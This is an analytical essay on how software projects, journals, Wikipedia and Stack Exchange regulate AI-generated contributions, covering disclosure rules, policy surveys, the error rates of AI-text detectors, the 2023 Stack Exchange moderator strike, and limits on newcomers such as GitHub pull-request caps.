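Linux kernel maintainers still want to know how contributors created a patch, according to a report from the kernel news site LWN quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a hostile blog post. The suggestion was to put this information in the cover letter that introduces a set of patches and leave it out of the permanent change log. That would give reviewers the warning they asked for but make it harder to search old changes for AI involvement. LPAR objects that nobody will be able to trace serious defects to model-written code. This is a loss in principle,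 though a tag on a tenth of the changes, without model names, would not have helped much with tracing.

LPAR also warns that unmarked AI code could make the kernel's licence unenforceable, because US copyright law may not protect such code. The post acknowledges that the courts have not settled the matter.

### Answering for the work

Each Linux kernel patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, with which the contributor certifies that they have the right to submit it. Under the kernel's rule, AI agents must not add this line. A human must add it, review all the AI-generated code, check the licensing and take full responsibility for the contribution.

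Many other projects do something similar. Yang and colleagues quote a rule from CloudNativePG, a tool for running databases, that contributors may never answer a reviewer's question with "The AI generated it". Curl's contributors have the same licensing and quality obligations whether or not they use AI, so the project needs no AI-specific rule for this purpose.

In practice, answering for a patch mostly means explaining it during review, fixing what the reviewer finds and perhaps helping to maintain it later. Reviewers can check the explanation by asking questions, which is an advantage over provenance rules. But contributors can paste in a model's answers, as Stenberg suspects some of curl's do. This may be why so many projects that accept AI-written code forbid AI-written conversation. One example in Hora and colleagues' survey is DuckDB, a database whose maintainers may hide comments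 they believe a model wrote. The responsibility rule then depends on a ban that is about as hard to enforce as any other and could burden contributors who write poorly in English. Directus, also in the survey, lets people use AI to draft, refine or translate their messages.

Projects cannot make contributors stay to maintain their code. If a one-time contributor's patch breaks something a year later, a maintainer will normally have to repair it, whatever the contributor promised. The policy of uv, a Python tool, reflects this by making contributors responsible for the code they publish and maintainers responsible for what they merge and release (Hora and Robbes, 2026, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*).

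Journals have more influence over contributors, because most authors publish under their real names and want to publish again. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidelines many journals follow, said that AI cannot be listed as an author and told researchers to declare its use. He and Bu (2025) report in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* that Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley updated their rules to cover acceptable uses, disclosure and responsibility. *Science* permits AI help with writing if authors clearly declare it.

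Excluding AI from authorship ensures that editors can question every listed author about the work and hold them to account. It does not restrict how anyone writes a paper. A few researchers have tried the opposite. For example, Stanford's Open Conference of AI Agents for Science required an AI as first author.

### What the surveys counted

Posch wrote that most open-source projects had banned or heavily curtailed AI contributions. The surveys do not support the "banned" part.

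Yang and colleagues screened the 800 projects with the most stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub and found 37 with explicit rules on AI contributions. Links in those rules led them to 30 more cases, some of them foundations or other communities. They read all the policies as they stood in February 2026. In 40 of the 67 cases, the main approach was to accept AI work under special conditions, such as disclosure or proof of testing. Fourteen mainly rejected it, and 13 relied on their ordinary quality standards. These counts are not estimates of how common each approach is in open source generally, and following links probably favors projects that other projects cite as models.

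Hora and Robbes searched the contribution guidelines of 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found 118 AI policies. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 22% discouraged them, 51% required disclosure, and 74% required a human to oversee the work. A larger survey followed in September 2026, when Hora and colleagues covered 2,000 popular projects and added 36 well-known projects and organisations that they chose themselves. They read and classified 281 policies. On a test sample of 30 policies, two of them working separately agreed on 90% of the classifications. The main results were:

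| Rule | Share of the 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI in code | 14.9% |
| Forbids AI in every kind of contribution | 5.3% |
| Requires disclosure | 48.8% |
| Explicitly does not require disclosure | 4.6% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Holds the contributor responsible | 43.4% |

None of the policies exempts contributors from responsibility, though more than half don't mention responsibility at all. Some of the projects that explicitly don't require disclosure have maintainers who see AI as an ordinary tool. The ClickHouse database project, for example, compares AI to a keyboard.

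Hora and colleagues take the rise from 78% to 83.3% as a sign that projects are not becoming more restrictive. The comparison is weak because the second survey included less popular projects and its negative category was "forbidden" rather than "discouraged". The earlier survey counted Mastodon, a social network whose developers "generally do not encourage" AI-assisted contributions, among the 22%. Such a mild policy might not have counted as a prohibition in the later survey.

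All these percentages describe projects with written AI policies, which the September survey found in 245 of the 2,000 popular projects, or about 12%. In the rest, a newcomer presumably has to learn maintainers' views on AI from how they react, or from rules outside the files the survey searched.

Contributors who do find a policy can still get the details wrong, especially if they work on several projects, because the rules differ. Kafka, a data-streaming system, accepts a "Co-Authored-By" line as disclosure, while RustPython forbids it and asks for "Assisted-by" instead. The Requests library tells contributors to delete any line that credits a model as co-author. Other projects require disclosure only when AI did a "significant" or "substantial" part of the work. The game engine Godot is more specific and presumes that changes of under 15 lines are trivial.

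### How many people declare AI use

Yang and colleagues note that little is known about how many software contributors comply with disclosure rules. The kernel's 10% figure has no reliable denominator. Raskin and colleagues sampled pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop and found a declaration of AI use in only 13.9% of them, but these contributors are unlikely to be typical.

The best data come from journals. He and Bu collected the AI policies of 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their fields by a standard ranking. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required disclosure, 27 prohibited authors from using AI, two allowed it without disclosure, and the other 1,529 had no identifiable policy. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure. He and Bu also estimated the amount of AI-written text in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025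 by comparing word patterns across large groups of papers. The amount rose at about the same rate in journals with and without policies.

He and Bu conclude that policies have failed to restrain AI use, which is weak evidence against disclosure rules because those rules permit AI. Their finding that few papers disclose AI use is more relevant. Of the 75,172 papers published since the start of 2023 whose full text they had, only 76, about 0.1%, declared AI help with writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the beginning of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but they estimate that even then, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for each one that declared it.

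These figures may exaggerate the dishonesty. He and Bu counted statements in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but some journals ask for them elsewhere, for example just before the references, in a cover letter or in the submission system. The method also cannot distinguish text written by a model from text a model corrected for grammar, and authors may not realise that light editing counts. Formulaic technical prose and the English of non-native speakers can produce false signs of AI. He and Bu also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to affect papers already in the pipeline.

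Only very large errors could close a gap of 40 to 1, though, and another detail suggests the rules had little effect. Two thirds of the declarations appeared in journals with AI policies, and about 70% of all the journals had such policies. If those journals also published about 70% of the sampled papers, authors declared AI use no more often in journals with a policy than in those without one.

### Whether disclosure punishes the honest

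Critics of disclosure argue that it penalizes those who comply. An author who admits to using AI invites stricter scrutiny and doubts about their originality, while one who doesn't will probably not be caught. He and Bu suggest these fears as one explanation for the low rate of declarations, though they did not test it. The penalty may also affect authors in non-English-speaking countries more, since He and Bu found that AI-written text increased faster in papers from those countries.

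More seriously, declarations can be misleading when only some contributors are honest. Suppose a project receives 100 patches, 50 of them made with AI. Careful contributors made 25 of the AI patches, and 5% of these are faulty. Careless contributors made the other 25, and 20% of those are faulty. Of the 50 patches made without AI, 5% are faulty. A reviewer has time to read 25 patches closely.

A reviewer who picks 25 of 100 patches at random will read about 2.2 faulty ones on average. If everyone declares AI use and the reviewer picks from the declared patches, that number rises to about 3.1. If only the careful contributors declare, picking from the declared patches lowers it to about 1.3, so the disclosure rule makes the review worse than picking at random. The reviewer would then do better to read 25 of the undeclared patches, which would include 2.5 faulty ones.

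Supporters reply that reviewers have too little time to read everything with equal care, and that declarations help them decide where to spend it. Several kernel developers said they use declarations this way. Yang and colleagues report that the maintainers of Spec Kit, a programming toolkit, told contributors that concealing AI use makes it harder to judge how much scrutiny to apply. The example above supports this argument as long as most careless contributors also declare their AI use. Disclosure doesn't have to make reviewers more suspicious, because they might ask different questions about an AI-assisted patch, such as whether its tests check anything.

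Some projects try to make it easier for contributors to be honest about AI use. Kornia, a computer-vision library, asks contributors to label their work as human-written, AI-assisted or AI-generated, and promises not to punish anyone for misjudging the boundary between the last two. Deno, a tool for running JavaScript, doesn't penalize AI use but rejects pull requests on suspicion of undeclared use, according to Hora and colleagues. Deno's policy gives AI users a reason to declare it, but people who used no AI risk being wrongly rejected if their work looks machine-made.

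The disagreement depends on two things that researchers could measure, the first being how reviewers treat a declaration. Researchers could give reviewers the same patches, some sound and some with known faults, and attach an AI declaration to a random half. If the declaration led reviewers to refuse more sound patches without finding more faults, the critics would be right about the harm. If reviewers found more faults in the same total reading time and accepted sound patches about as often, the result would favor the supporters.

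The other question is which contributors declare their AI use. To find out, researchers would need to know who actually used AI, perhaps from contributors who agreed to share their tools' logs. They could then compare fault rates between AI users who declared it and those who did not. Tools that recorded AI use automatically would reduce the problem of only some contributors declaring it. Yang and colleagues mention one proposed format, Agent Trace, that would attribute individual lines of code to a model, although a contributor who wanted to hide AI use could presumably delete the record.

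The kernel's abandoned tag could provide a first, rough answer. Kernel developers who fix a bug normally add a "Fixes" line identifying the change that introduced it. Researchers could therefore compare how often these lines identify AI-tagged changes and similar untagged ones. A lower rate for tagged changes would suggest that the people who declared AI use were more careful, or that the tag made reviewers more careful. To tell which, researchers would need to know how closely reviewers had read each patch.

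## Proving that a contribution was made with AI

When contributors don't declare their AI use, a project has to look for other evidence that a model wrote the contribution or that nobody checked it before submitting it. The project needs proof of AI use to enforce a ban or a disclosure rule, but only proof of carelessness to enforce a rule that makes contributors responsible for what they submit. Carelessness is often easier to prove because careless contributors leave mistakes that anyone can verify.

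### What each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence | AI use? | Lack of checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover chatbot text | Yes, with rare exceptions | Yes |
| Invented references | Likely but not certain | Yes, for the references |
| Writing style | No | No |
| A statistical detector's flag | Only a probability | No |
| Account behaviour | Not alone | Sometimes |
| A reviewer's impression | No | No |

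Some contributors paste in a chatbot's whole reply, so an encyclopedia article begins "Here is your article about…". Hardly anyone who had read the page would leave that in. In software, the nearest equivalent is an AI tool's signature on a code change. The signature proves AI use but not carelessness, because some tools add it automatically and an honest contributor may leave it in as a disclosure.

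Invented references are strong evidence of carelessness. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, an advice page by volunteer editors, includes a passage about a restaurant in Adelaide that mentioned ABC News coverage and cited a reference that did not exist. A false reference doesn't quite prove AI use, because people also make up references or copy bad ones. But it shows that the contributor never opened the source, which is a good reason to remove the claim whoever wrote it. Chatbots that can search the web also attach claims to real sources that don't support them, which a reviewer can notice only by reading the source.

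Most of the guide is about style. For example, models tend to inflate the importance of ordinary things, such as by calling the founding of Catalonia's statistics office "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". But models learned to write partly from Wikipedia, so human editors use many of the same phrases. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, written for a group of Wikipedia editors who look for AI text, tells members to check when someone added a suspicious passage. Text from before 2023 is almost certainly human, and searches for the listed signs turn it up "startlingly often". The signs also differ between models, and writers who know them can avoid them, so style can help editors decide where to look but doesn't settle who wrote something.

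An account's behaviour can suggest that its owner isn't checking their work. Someone who posts several long answers within a few minutes probably hasn't tested them, though they may have written them beforehand. Stack Exchange (2023) told its moderators to treat suspicious timing only as a reason to examine the quality of the posts. Wikipedia's guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* gives timing more weight, but only once editors have other grounds for attributing AI use to someone. They can then compare the timing and pattern of the person's other edits with those that are very likely AI-generated. Software projects sometimes use weaker signals. Raskin and colleagues describe a bot that flags accounts that have copied unusually many projects in a day, as well as new accounts, which honest newcomers also have.

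A reviewer's impression is usually based on the contribution's style and the reviewer's knowledge of the subject. It may be accurate, but other people can't easily examine it, and the accused contributor has nothing specific to answer.

### How often a flag is right

A statistical detector scores text by how closely its patterns resemble a model's output and flags anything above a chosen threshold. The chance that a flag is correct depends on the detector's error rates and on how much of the text the project receives is AI-generated.

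Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. If 15% of a site's 10,000 submissions are AI text, the detector flags 1,350 of the 1,500 AI submissions and 85 of the 8,500 human ones, so about 94% of its flags are right. If only 1% of the submissions are AI text, the same detector flags 90 of the 100 AI submissions and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so only about 48% of its flags are right.

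In general, if *p* is the share of submissions that are AI text, *s* is the share of AI text the detector catches and *w* is the share of human text it wrongly flags, the proportion of correct flags is

*sp* / (*sp* + *w*(1 − *p*)).

The table shows this proportion for detectors that catch 90% of AI text.

| Human text wrongly flagged | 1% of submissions are AI text | 15% are | 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|
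| 1% | 48% | 94% | 99% |
| 12% | 7% | 57% | 88% |
| 32% | 3% | 33% | 74% |

The two higher error rates come from Stack Exchange, whose staff ran detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release. The detectors wrongly flagged about 32% of these posts. Requiring several detectors to agree reduced the error rate to about 12%, but this rule would also miss more AI text, so the assumed 90% is a high estimate of how much it would catch.

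These are 2023 figures, and some newer detectors seem to be much better. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a review by Wiki Education, which supports Wikipedia assignments for students, found one called Pangram "highly accurate" on Wikipedia text. But Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing warns that detectors still make a significant number of errors, and that paraphrasing, formatting changes and text from models they weren't trained on can all mislead them. A project that wants to use a detector could repeat Stack Exchange's test on its own old contributions, which are a ready-made sample of human work.

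A good average can also hide large differences between groups of writers. Research that Stack Exchange cited found that detectors misclassified roughly 45 to 80% of writing by non-native English speakers. All the detectors were wrong on about 19% of the samples, so requiring them to agree gave these writers only limited protection. Newer tools may be fairer, but an overall error rate can't show that. Suppose a ninth of the honest submissions in the example come from second-language writers, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of theirs and 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is still 1%, but second-language writers receive 47 of the 85 wrongful flags.

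Small error rates also add up for people who contribute often. At a 1% error rate, someone who submits 50 pieces of their own writing has about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful flag if the errors are independent. But the errors probably aren't independent. Stack Exchange's staff noted that a detector that misjudges one of a person's posts is more likely to misjudge others. Some honest contributors would then be flagged repeatedly and others never, so a moderator would be wrong to treat a second flag as confirmation of the first.

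The same arithmetic applies to human judges. Wikipedia's guide cites a 2025 preprint in which heavy users of language models could tell whether a model had written an article about 90% of the time, while people who rarely used them did little better than chance. The guide concludes that an expert who tags ten pages as AI-generated has probably made one mistake, which is true only if about half the pages the expert looks at are AI-generated. If 15% are, and the expert is equally accurate on both kinds, about four of the ten tags are wrong. An editor who only examines pages that already look suspicious will do better, because a larger share of those pages are AI-generated.

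### AI's share of new Wikipedia articles

Detectors are better suited to estimating how much AI text a site receives than to judging individuals. A researcher who knows a detector's error rates can correct the total without knowing which flags were wrong. If the detector flags a share *g* of all submissions, a share *s* of AI submissions and a share *w* of human submissions, the estimated AI share is (*g* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*).

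In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) calibrated detectors so that they wrongly flagged 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. At that setting, they flagged over 5% of newly created English articles. If the detectors flagged exactly 5% and caught 90% of the AI-generated articles, then about 4.5% of the new articles were AI-generated and roughly one flag in five was wrong.

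Later estimates are much higher. IEEE Spectrum's *Inside Wikipedia's Cleanup of AI-Generated Content* gives detector-based estimates for new English articles and drafts of about 20% in late 2025 and 15 to 16% in early 2026. Brooks and colleagues did not count drafts, so some of the increase since their study may come from including them. The fall in early 2026 might mean that stricter rules discouraged people from submitting AI text, or that more of it escaped detection. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written pages, that would add less than one percentage point to either estimate, so missed AI text is probably the greater source of error.

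If around 15% of new pages are AI-generated, a detector as good as the one in the example would usually be right when it flagged a page. Its flags would be much less reliable for edits by long-standing members if only 1% of those edits were AI-generated.

### The Stack Exchange dispute

Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators banned AI answers on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release. Those who happened to be on the site that weekend made the rule. They consulted the company that runs the network, but called the ban temporary because they didn't think they had the right to impose a permanent one. They couldn't read every answer closely, so they dealt with users instead of individual posts. Under Stack Overflow's policy, moderators sanction people they believe have used AI, "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". They could go straight to a 30-day suspension. The company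 later let each site in the network choose its own rule on AI content.

On 29 May 2023 the company privately told moderators to stop using detectors as evidence and to stop suspending people for AI-generated content in general. The next day it published a shorter version asking for a "very strict standard of evidence", as IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) reported. Under the much stricter private version, moderators could act only if the author freely admitted using AI for that contribution, and they were not to ask for an admission. Obvious leftovers, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff date, counted as an admission. Moderators had to ignore or decline reports based on detectors or intuition.

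The company's main evidence was its test of old posts. It also estimated that if a post was flagged whenever either of two detectors flagged it, about half of human posts would be wrongly flagged, and concluded that half the flagged posts could be human-written. This doesn't follow, because the share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many posts are AI text. If such a pair of detectors caught 90% of AI text, about 76% of its flags would be wrong when 15% of posts were AI text, and about 36% when half were. The company was right that the detectors were too unreliable for suspensions, but nobody can work out from the false-flag rate alone how many past suspensions were wrong.

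The company also compared each country's suspensions for AI use with its level of participation. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many as their participation would predict, those in Bangladesh 2.7 times and those in India 1.75 times. American users received 0.6 times as many. Stack Exchange attributed this to detectors that were biased against non-native speakers, and to moderators whose instincts had been shaped by those detectors. A commenter replied that people in some countries might simply use ChatGPT more. Both could be true, but the company did not share the data, so outsiders could not test either.

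Moderators on Stack Overflow disputed the premise, saying that detectors had not been their main evidence. People could also easily evade the admission standard by denying that they had used AI, so, like disclosure rules, it caught only those who were honest. The company pointed out that moderators could still suspend people for repeatedly posting poor work. That doesn't require proof of AI use, but someone who knows the subject must judge the answers, and a shortage of such people was one reason for the ban.

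On 5 June 2023 moderators and other contributors went on strike. In an open letter, they objected that the new policy let false answers and plagiarism spread, and that the company had overridden the sites' own decisions. They were also angry about the difference between the private and public instructions, and about access to the network's data. Strikers stopped closing, deleting and flagging posts, and the volunteers who ran the network's spam detection system took it offline. Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice-president of community, told Gizmodo that 11% of moderators had stopped some of their work. He stood by the decision on detectors.

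Three representatives from each side negotiated for several weeks and reached an agreement on 2 August. Stack Exchange replaced the admission-only policy with an interim one that let moderators act on one strong sign of AI use, meaning something that doesn't occur in human-written posts, or on several weaker signs. Moderators would warn users first and suspend those who continued. They did not have to record the signs each time, but they had to be able to name them if the company asked.

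The list of signs stayed secret at the moderators' request, because people who knew it could remove the signs before posting. As a result, accused users cannot check whether the evidence against them meets the standard and depend on the company to do so. Before the strike, staff who received a complaint generally upheld the moderator's decision without asking for the reasons. The negotiators found that moderators had expected staff to ask, and the company changed its internal guidance.

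In the settlement, the company also promised moderators at least seven business days to comment on binding policies, and agreed not to order actions against ordinary users unless a public policy supported them. It agreed to warn people who pasted text into the answer box, because many of the users moderators had warned or suspended hadn't known about the ban.

Stack Overflow's ban is no longer temporary. The policy as revised on 29 July 2026 prohibits all AI-generated content except in personal profiles, and it also prohibits using a model to reword one's own answer. It doesn't specify what evidence moderators need. Other sites in the network have different rules. Server Fault, a site for system administrators, allows AI text if the contributor references it. MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, will probably delete a post if moderators judge that a model produced the mathematics,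 according to its help page *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reported that the company has tested AI-written answers on some of the network's sites to reduce the number of unanswered questions.

### How much proof a decision needs

The right standard of proof depends partly on the harm a mistake would do. Suppose punishing an honest contributor does harm *h*, and letting an AI user go does harm *m*. Punishing then does less harm on average than letting the contributor go once the probability of AI use exceeds *h* / (*h* + *m*). If a wrongful suspension is nine times as bad as a missed AI user, moderators should be at least 90% sure of AI use before suspending someone. A flag from the detector in the example would be enough when 15% of submissions are AI text, but far from enough when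 1% are. Asking a contributor a polite question does little harm, so a weak suspicion can justify it.

arXiv asks for incontrovertible evidence before it penalises authors for unchecked AI output. Wikipedia's editors chose a similarly demanding standard for deleting pages quickly. Deletion normally follows a seven-day discussion, which is slow when a model can write a page in seconds. In August 2025 they adopted criterion G15, which lets an administrator delete certain AI-generated pages without that discussion, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported. One reviewer who supported it, quoted in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, described being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

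G15 requires evidence of both AI use and a lack of checking. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* says it covers pages that only a language model could plausibly have produced and that can be assumed to have had no reasonable human review. The accepted signs are chatbot text meant for the user and references that are invented or plainly irrelevant. *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, from heise online, gives the example of a paper about a beetle species cited in an article on computer science. A writing style that strongly resembles a chatbot's is not enough on its own.

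Contributors can avoid G15 by removing the chatbot's greeting and making sure the references exist and are relevant. Removing the greeting takes seconds and doesn't improve the article. Checking the references at least eliminates one kind of error, so this part of the test improves articles even when people try to get around it.

Since the March 2026 guideline, Wikipedia has banned much more AI text than editors can delete under G15. A tidy article with real references may still break the ban, but if its author denies using AI, editors have to use a slower process or find something wrong with the article itself.

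G15's strictness doesn't protect editors from accusations made in other ways. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion on Discourse's own forum, a Wikipedia editor with 16 years' experience says they were falsely accused of adding AI text to an article they had mostly written. Wikipedia's arbitration committee summarily dismissed the editor's complaint, and the Wikimedia Foundation rejected it without giving a reason. This is one side of an unresolved dispute, so it isn't clear whether the accusation was false. But a falsely accused editor has no simple way to prove that they wrote their own text.

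### Maintainers' discretion

Software maintainers rarely have to prove AI use. Nobody is entitled to have a pull request merged, so a maintainer can close one on suspicion or because reading it would take too long. Raskin and colleagues found 1,786 pull requests that had been flagged as slop. Maintainers merged 11 of them (0.6%) and closed half of the rejected ones within about six and a half hours. By comparison, projects merged about 85% of pull requests in a study from before AI coding tools.

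Few of the contributors had declared AI use, and maintainers' questions led to a declaration in only another 1.6% of cases. In the remaining cases, a claim of AI use needed other evidence, which maintainers seldom cited. Only seven of the closures or flags were based on an AI fingerprint, such as a signature. In 117 cases the maintainer's only explanation was that the work looked AI-generated, and bots gave the same explanation in 54. In 439 cases the maintainer gave no reason. Raskin and colleagues describe these 439 as most of the pull requests, but they are about a quarter.

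Maintainers often named a fault that would have justified refusal whoever wrote the code. They said that the changes made no sense in 122 cases and were pointless in 92. They also said that 76 duplicated an open pull request, 67 lacked evidence of testing, and 64 did not fix the underlying problem. Some pull requests had more than one reason. These explanations may not fully reflect how maintainers decided. A maintainer who suspects AI at a glance may then look for a failed test to cite, because that reason is easier to defend.

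The two projects that supplied about 42% of the flagged pull requests, Transformers and Click, also account for 339 of the 439 unexplained cases. Transformers, a machine-learning library, has rejected AI-generated code from first-time contributors. Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, does not allow generative AI at all. In the other 74 projects, maintainers gave no reason in 100 cases, about one in ten, and in another 79 said only that the work looked AI-generated. Closing pull requests without explanation therefore seems to be concentrated in a few projects. Raskin and colleagues suggest that maintainers there may be tired, may have a policy of not arguing, or may discuss their reasons in private.

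The study can't show how many of these decisions were false rejections, because nobody independently checked whether a model had written the code or whether the code was any good. Contributors protested in only 4.1% of cases, which Raskin and colleagues treat as partial evidence that maintainers were usually right. This evidence is weak, because a first-time contributor who is refused within hours without a reason may not bother to argue. The study also doesn't cover pull requests that maintainers closed without calling them slop.

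Some projects that suspect AI use ask contributors to show that they tested their change. Refined GitHub, a browser extension, uses a bot that tells contributors whose pull requests look AI-generated to include a screenshot or video if they are human and have tested the change. An honest contributor can do this, whereas proving that they didn't use AI is close to impossible. People who used AI can supply a screenshot too, which would be a problem for a project that bans AI, but a project that only wants tested code would have some evidence that the change works.

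## Limits on what newcomers may submit

Checking each contribution takes time even when reviewers reject nearly all of them, so many projects also limit what newcomers can submit. A project can cap the number of contributions a person submits, restrict the type of work they attempt, withhold their work from readers until somebody approves it, or allow only certain people to contribute at all.

| Limit on | Too many contributions | Faulty contributions | Malicious contributions |
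|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Helps if a few people send many | Little effect | Little effect, since one is enough |
| Type of work | Helps for the excluded type | Helps if that type is often faulty | Helps a little, since small changes can also do harm |
| Publication before approval | Adds a queue | Helps if reviewers notice the faults | Helps if reviewers notice the harm |
| Entry | Helps | Keeps out sound work too | Helps only against outsiders |

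Software projects already reviewed outsiders' code before merging it, so their new limits mostly concern how many contributions newcomers may submit, what kinds, and who may submit them. Requiring approval before publication is a bigger change for Wikipedia.

### GitHub's controls

Until 2026, a GitHub project that wanted fewer pull requests from strangers had little more than temporary restrictions, meant as a cooling-off period. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced two permanent restrictions in February. A project can switch off pull requests entirely, which also hides the existing ones, or limit opening them to collaborators, who already have the right to change the code. Everyone else can still read and comment.

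On 17 June, GitHub added a milder option that caps how many pull requests each outsider can have open in a project at once. Someone who reaches the cap has to wait for a decision on one of their pull requests, or close one themselves, before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Pull requests opened by a person's AI agent count towards that person's cap.

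Later that month, GitHub extended the collaborators-only setting to issues, the threads where people report bugs and request features. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, considers this more serious than the limits on code because people who don't program report problems mainly through issues. In August, organisations with many projects became able to manage caps centrally, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level*.

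Chiang reports that the most recent change, on 28 October, lets projects automatically exempt people from the cap if their account is older than a set number of days, or if the project has merged a set number of their pull requests. The second exemption turns the cap into a form of probation, because a newcomer escapes it by doing work that maintainers accept. Account age is a much weaker signal. An age requirement slows down someone with a new account, but anyone who plans ahead can open several accounts and wait.

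### What a cap can achieve

A cap limits how many pull requests a person can have open at once, so the number they can submit over time depends on how fast maintainers close them. If the cap is *k* and a pull request stays open for *T* days on average, one person can submit at most *k*/*T* a day. The rejected pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied stayed open for an average of 3.25 days. At that rate, a cap of two would still let a persistent newcomer submit about four a week. The cap is strictest in projects that respond slowly, where it also delays honest newcomers the longest.

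A cap also does not limit how many newcomers can submit. The 1,786 pull requests in that study came from 1,074 people. A lifetime limit of one per person across all the projects would have prevented 712 of them, or 40%. A real cap would have prevented fewer, because it applies to only one project or organisation and frees a place whenever a maintainer closes a pull request. It would have had more effect on the most prolific contributor, who opened 52.

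Some projects have trouble with individuals who submit a lot. Lamb (2026) writes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that contributors to DataFusion, a database query engine, sometimes opened more than ten pull requests in a day, and that the project introduced caps as a result.

The evidence that caps work is testimony from maintainers. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes three. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, said the cap had "helped us want to review pull requests again", because he no longer expected the same person to have opened five or ten worthless ones. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, said it kept enthusiastic users to a number of pull requests that maintainers could handle. The third, from the AI agent project OpenClaw, welcomed the feature but didn't describe any effect.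 GitHub chose these quotations to promote the feature soon after its launch, and gave no figures for review times or for newcomers who left. Tindle's remark is still interesting because it concerns morale, which counts of pull requests wouldn't measure.

GitHub acknowledges that a cap in one project does not stop someone from opening pull requests in hundreds of others, and says it is exploring ways to catch this.

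### Limits on the type of work

The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) requires contributors to the Godot game engine with three or fewer merged pull requests to get a maintainer's explicit permission before they add a feature or substantially reorganise existing code. They can fix bugs and improve the documentation without it. Large changes take longest to review and depend most on knowing how the parts of the project work together, so the rule saves more time than its effect on the number of pull requests would suggest. The restriction ends with a fourth merged pull request, so newcomers know what they need to do to lift it.

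The foundation says it wants to keep a route open for future maintainers. But its policy depends on more than a contributor's track record, and even experienced contributors may not use AI to write substantial pieces of code.

arXiv also limits a type of work, but for everyone. On 31 October 2025 it announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them following peer review. Authors have to supply proof, and review at a workshop generally doesn't count. arXiv presented this as a change of practice, because neither type had ever been on its official list of accepted content and moderators had let in good ones at their discretion. Computer science had started to receive hundreds of review articles a month, and arXiv described most of them as little more than annotated bibliographies.

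A survey of existing papers is probably the easiest kind of scientific article to produce with a language model, because it needs no experiment or proof. The arXiv rule requiring prior peer review therefore targets the submissions for which language models save the most effort. It applies equally to essays by famous professors and students, so it makes no use of what arXiv knows about its authors. It also moves the work of checking to journal and conference referees, who are also short of time, and delays timely arguments by the months peer review takes.

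### Approval before publication

On English Wikipedia, a new user can't publish an article directly until their account passes the first automatic threshold of four days and ten edits. Until then, they can submit a draft to Articles for Creation, where an experienced volunteer either publishes it or declines it with a reason. The user can usually revise a declined draft and resubmit it.

Draft review keeps bad first articles away from readers, but volunteers still have to read them. Trivial edits count towards the threshold for publishing without review, so draft review misses newcomers who know about the threshold and make the effort to reach it. Volunteers who check new articles after publication have to deal with what those newcomers publish.

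Pending changes similarly holds newcomers' edits to existing articles for review, but only on pages that administrators choose, usually because those pages attract vandalism. Reviewers look for vandalism, libel and obvious copyright violations but don't have to confirm that every statement is true, so a fluent edit containing an invented fact can be approved.

Some other language editions use a broader version of this system, called FlaggedRevs, which German Wikipedia has applied to all its articles since 2008. In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran and colleagues (2022) studied its effects by repeatedly measuring activity in 17 large editions. They found that it was very effective at keeping low-quality contributions from becoming visible. They also found some evidence that it discouraged people without accounts, but its effects on the amount and quality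 of contributions were moderate at most. They concluded that fears of serious damage to participation may be overstated.

The editions chose whether and when to adopt the system, so other changes at around the same time could have hidden a harm or produced an apparent one. The result also predates language models, when the number of edits awaiting approval depended on how many people were willing to make them. If AI multiplies those edits, honest newcomers will wait longer, which could discourage them more than the shorter waits did.

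### Limits on entry

arXiv has required endorsement since 2004. Before submitting to a subject area for the first time, an author needs an established author in that area to endorse them, unless they qualify automatically. The endorser confirms that the person's work is suitable for the subject and doesn't have to check that it is correct. An email address from a university or research institute used to be enough for many authors to qualify. Since January 2026 an author with such an address also needs an earlier arXiv paper in the area, or else a personal endorsement.

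arXiv's endorsement system filters people once and leaves their later papers to the moderators. A doctoral student whose supervisor publishes on arXiv can get endorsed easily, but an independent researcher who knows nobody in the field will find it hard, regardless of the quality of their papers. Some software projects now use a similar system called Vouch.

The best evidence on what projects lose by limiting entry concerns a much lower barrier, the requirement to create an account. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021), Hill and Shaw studied 136 wikis that suddenly introduced this requirement after letting anyone edit. Slightly more people created accounts, but both good and bad contributions fell, even among people who had already registered. The change deterred a large share of the low-quality contributions, but the vast majority of the contributions it deterred were of higher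 quality.

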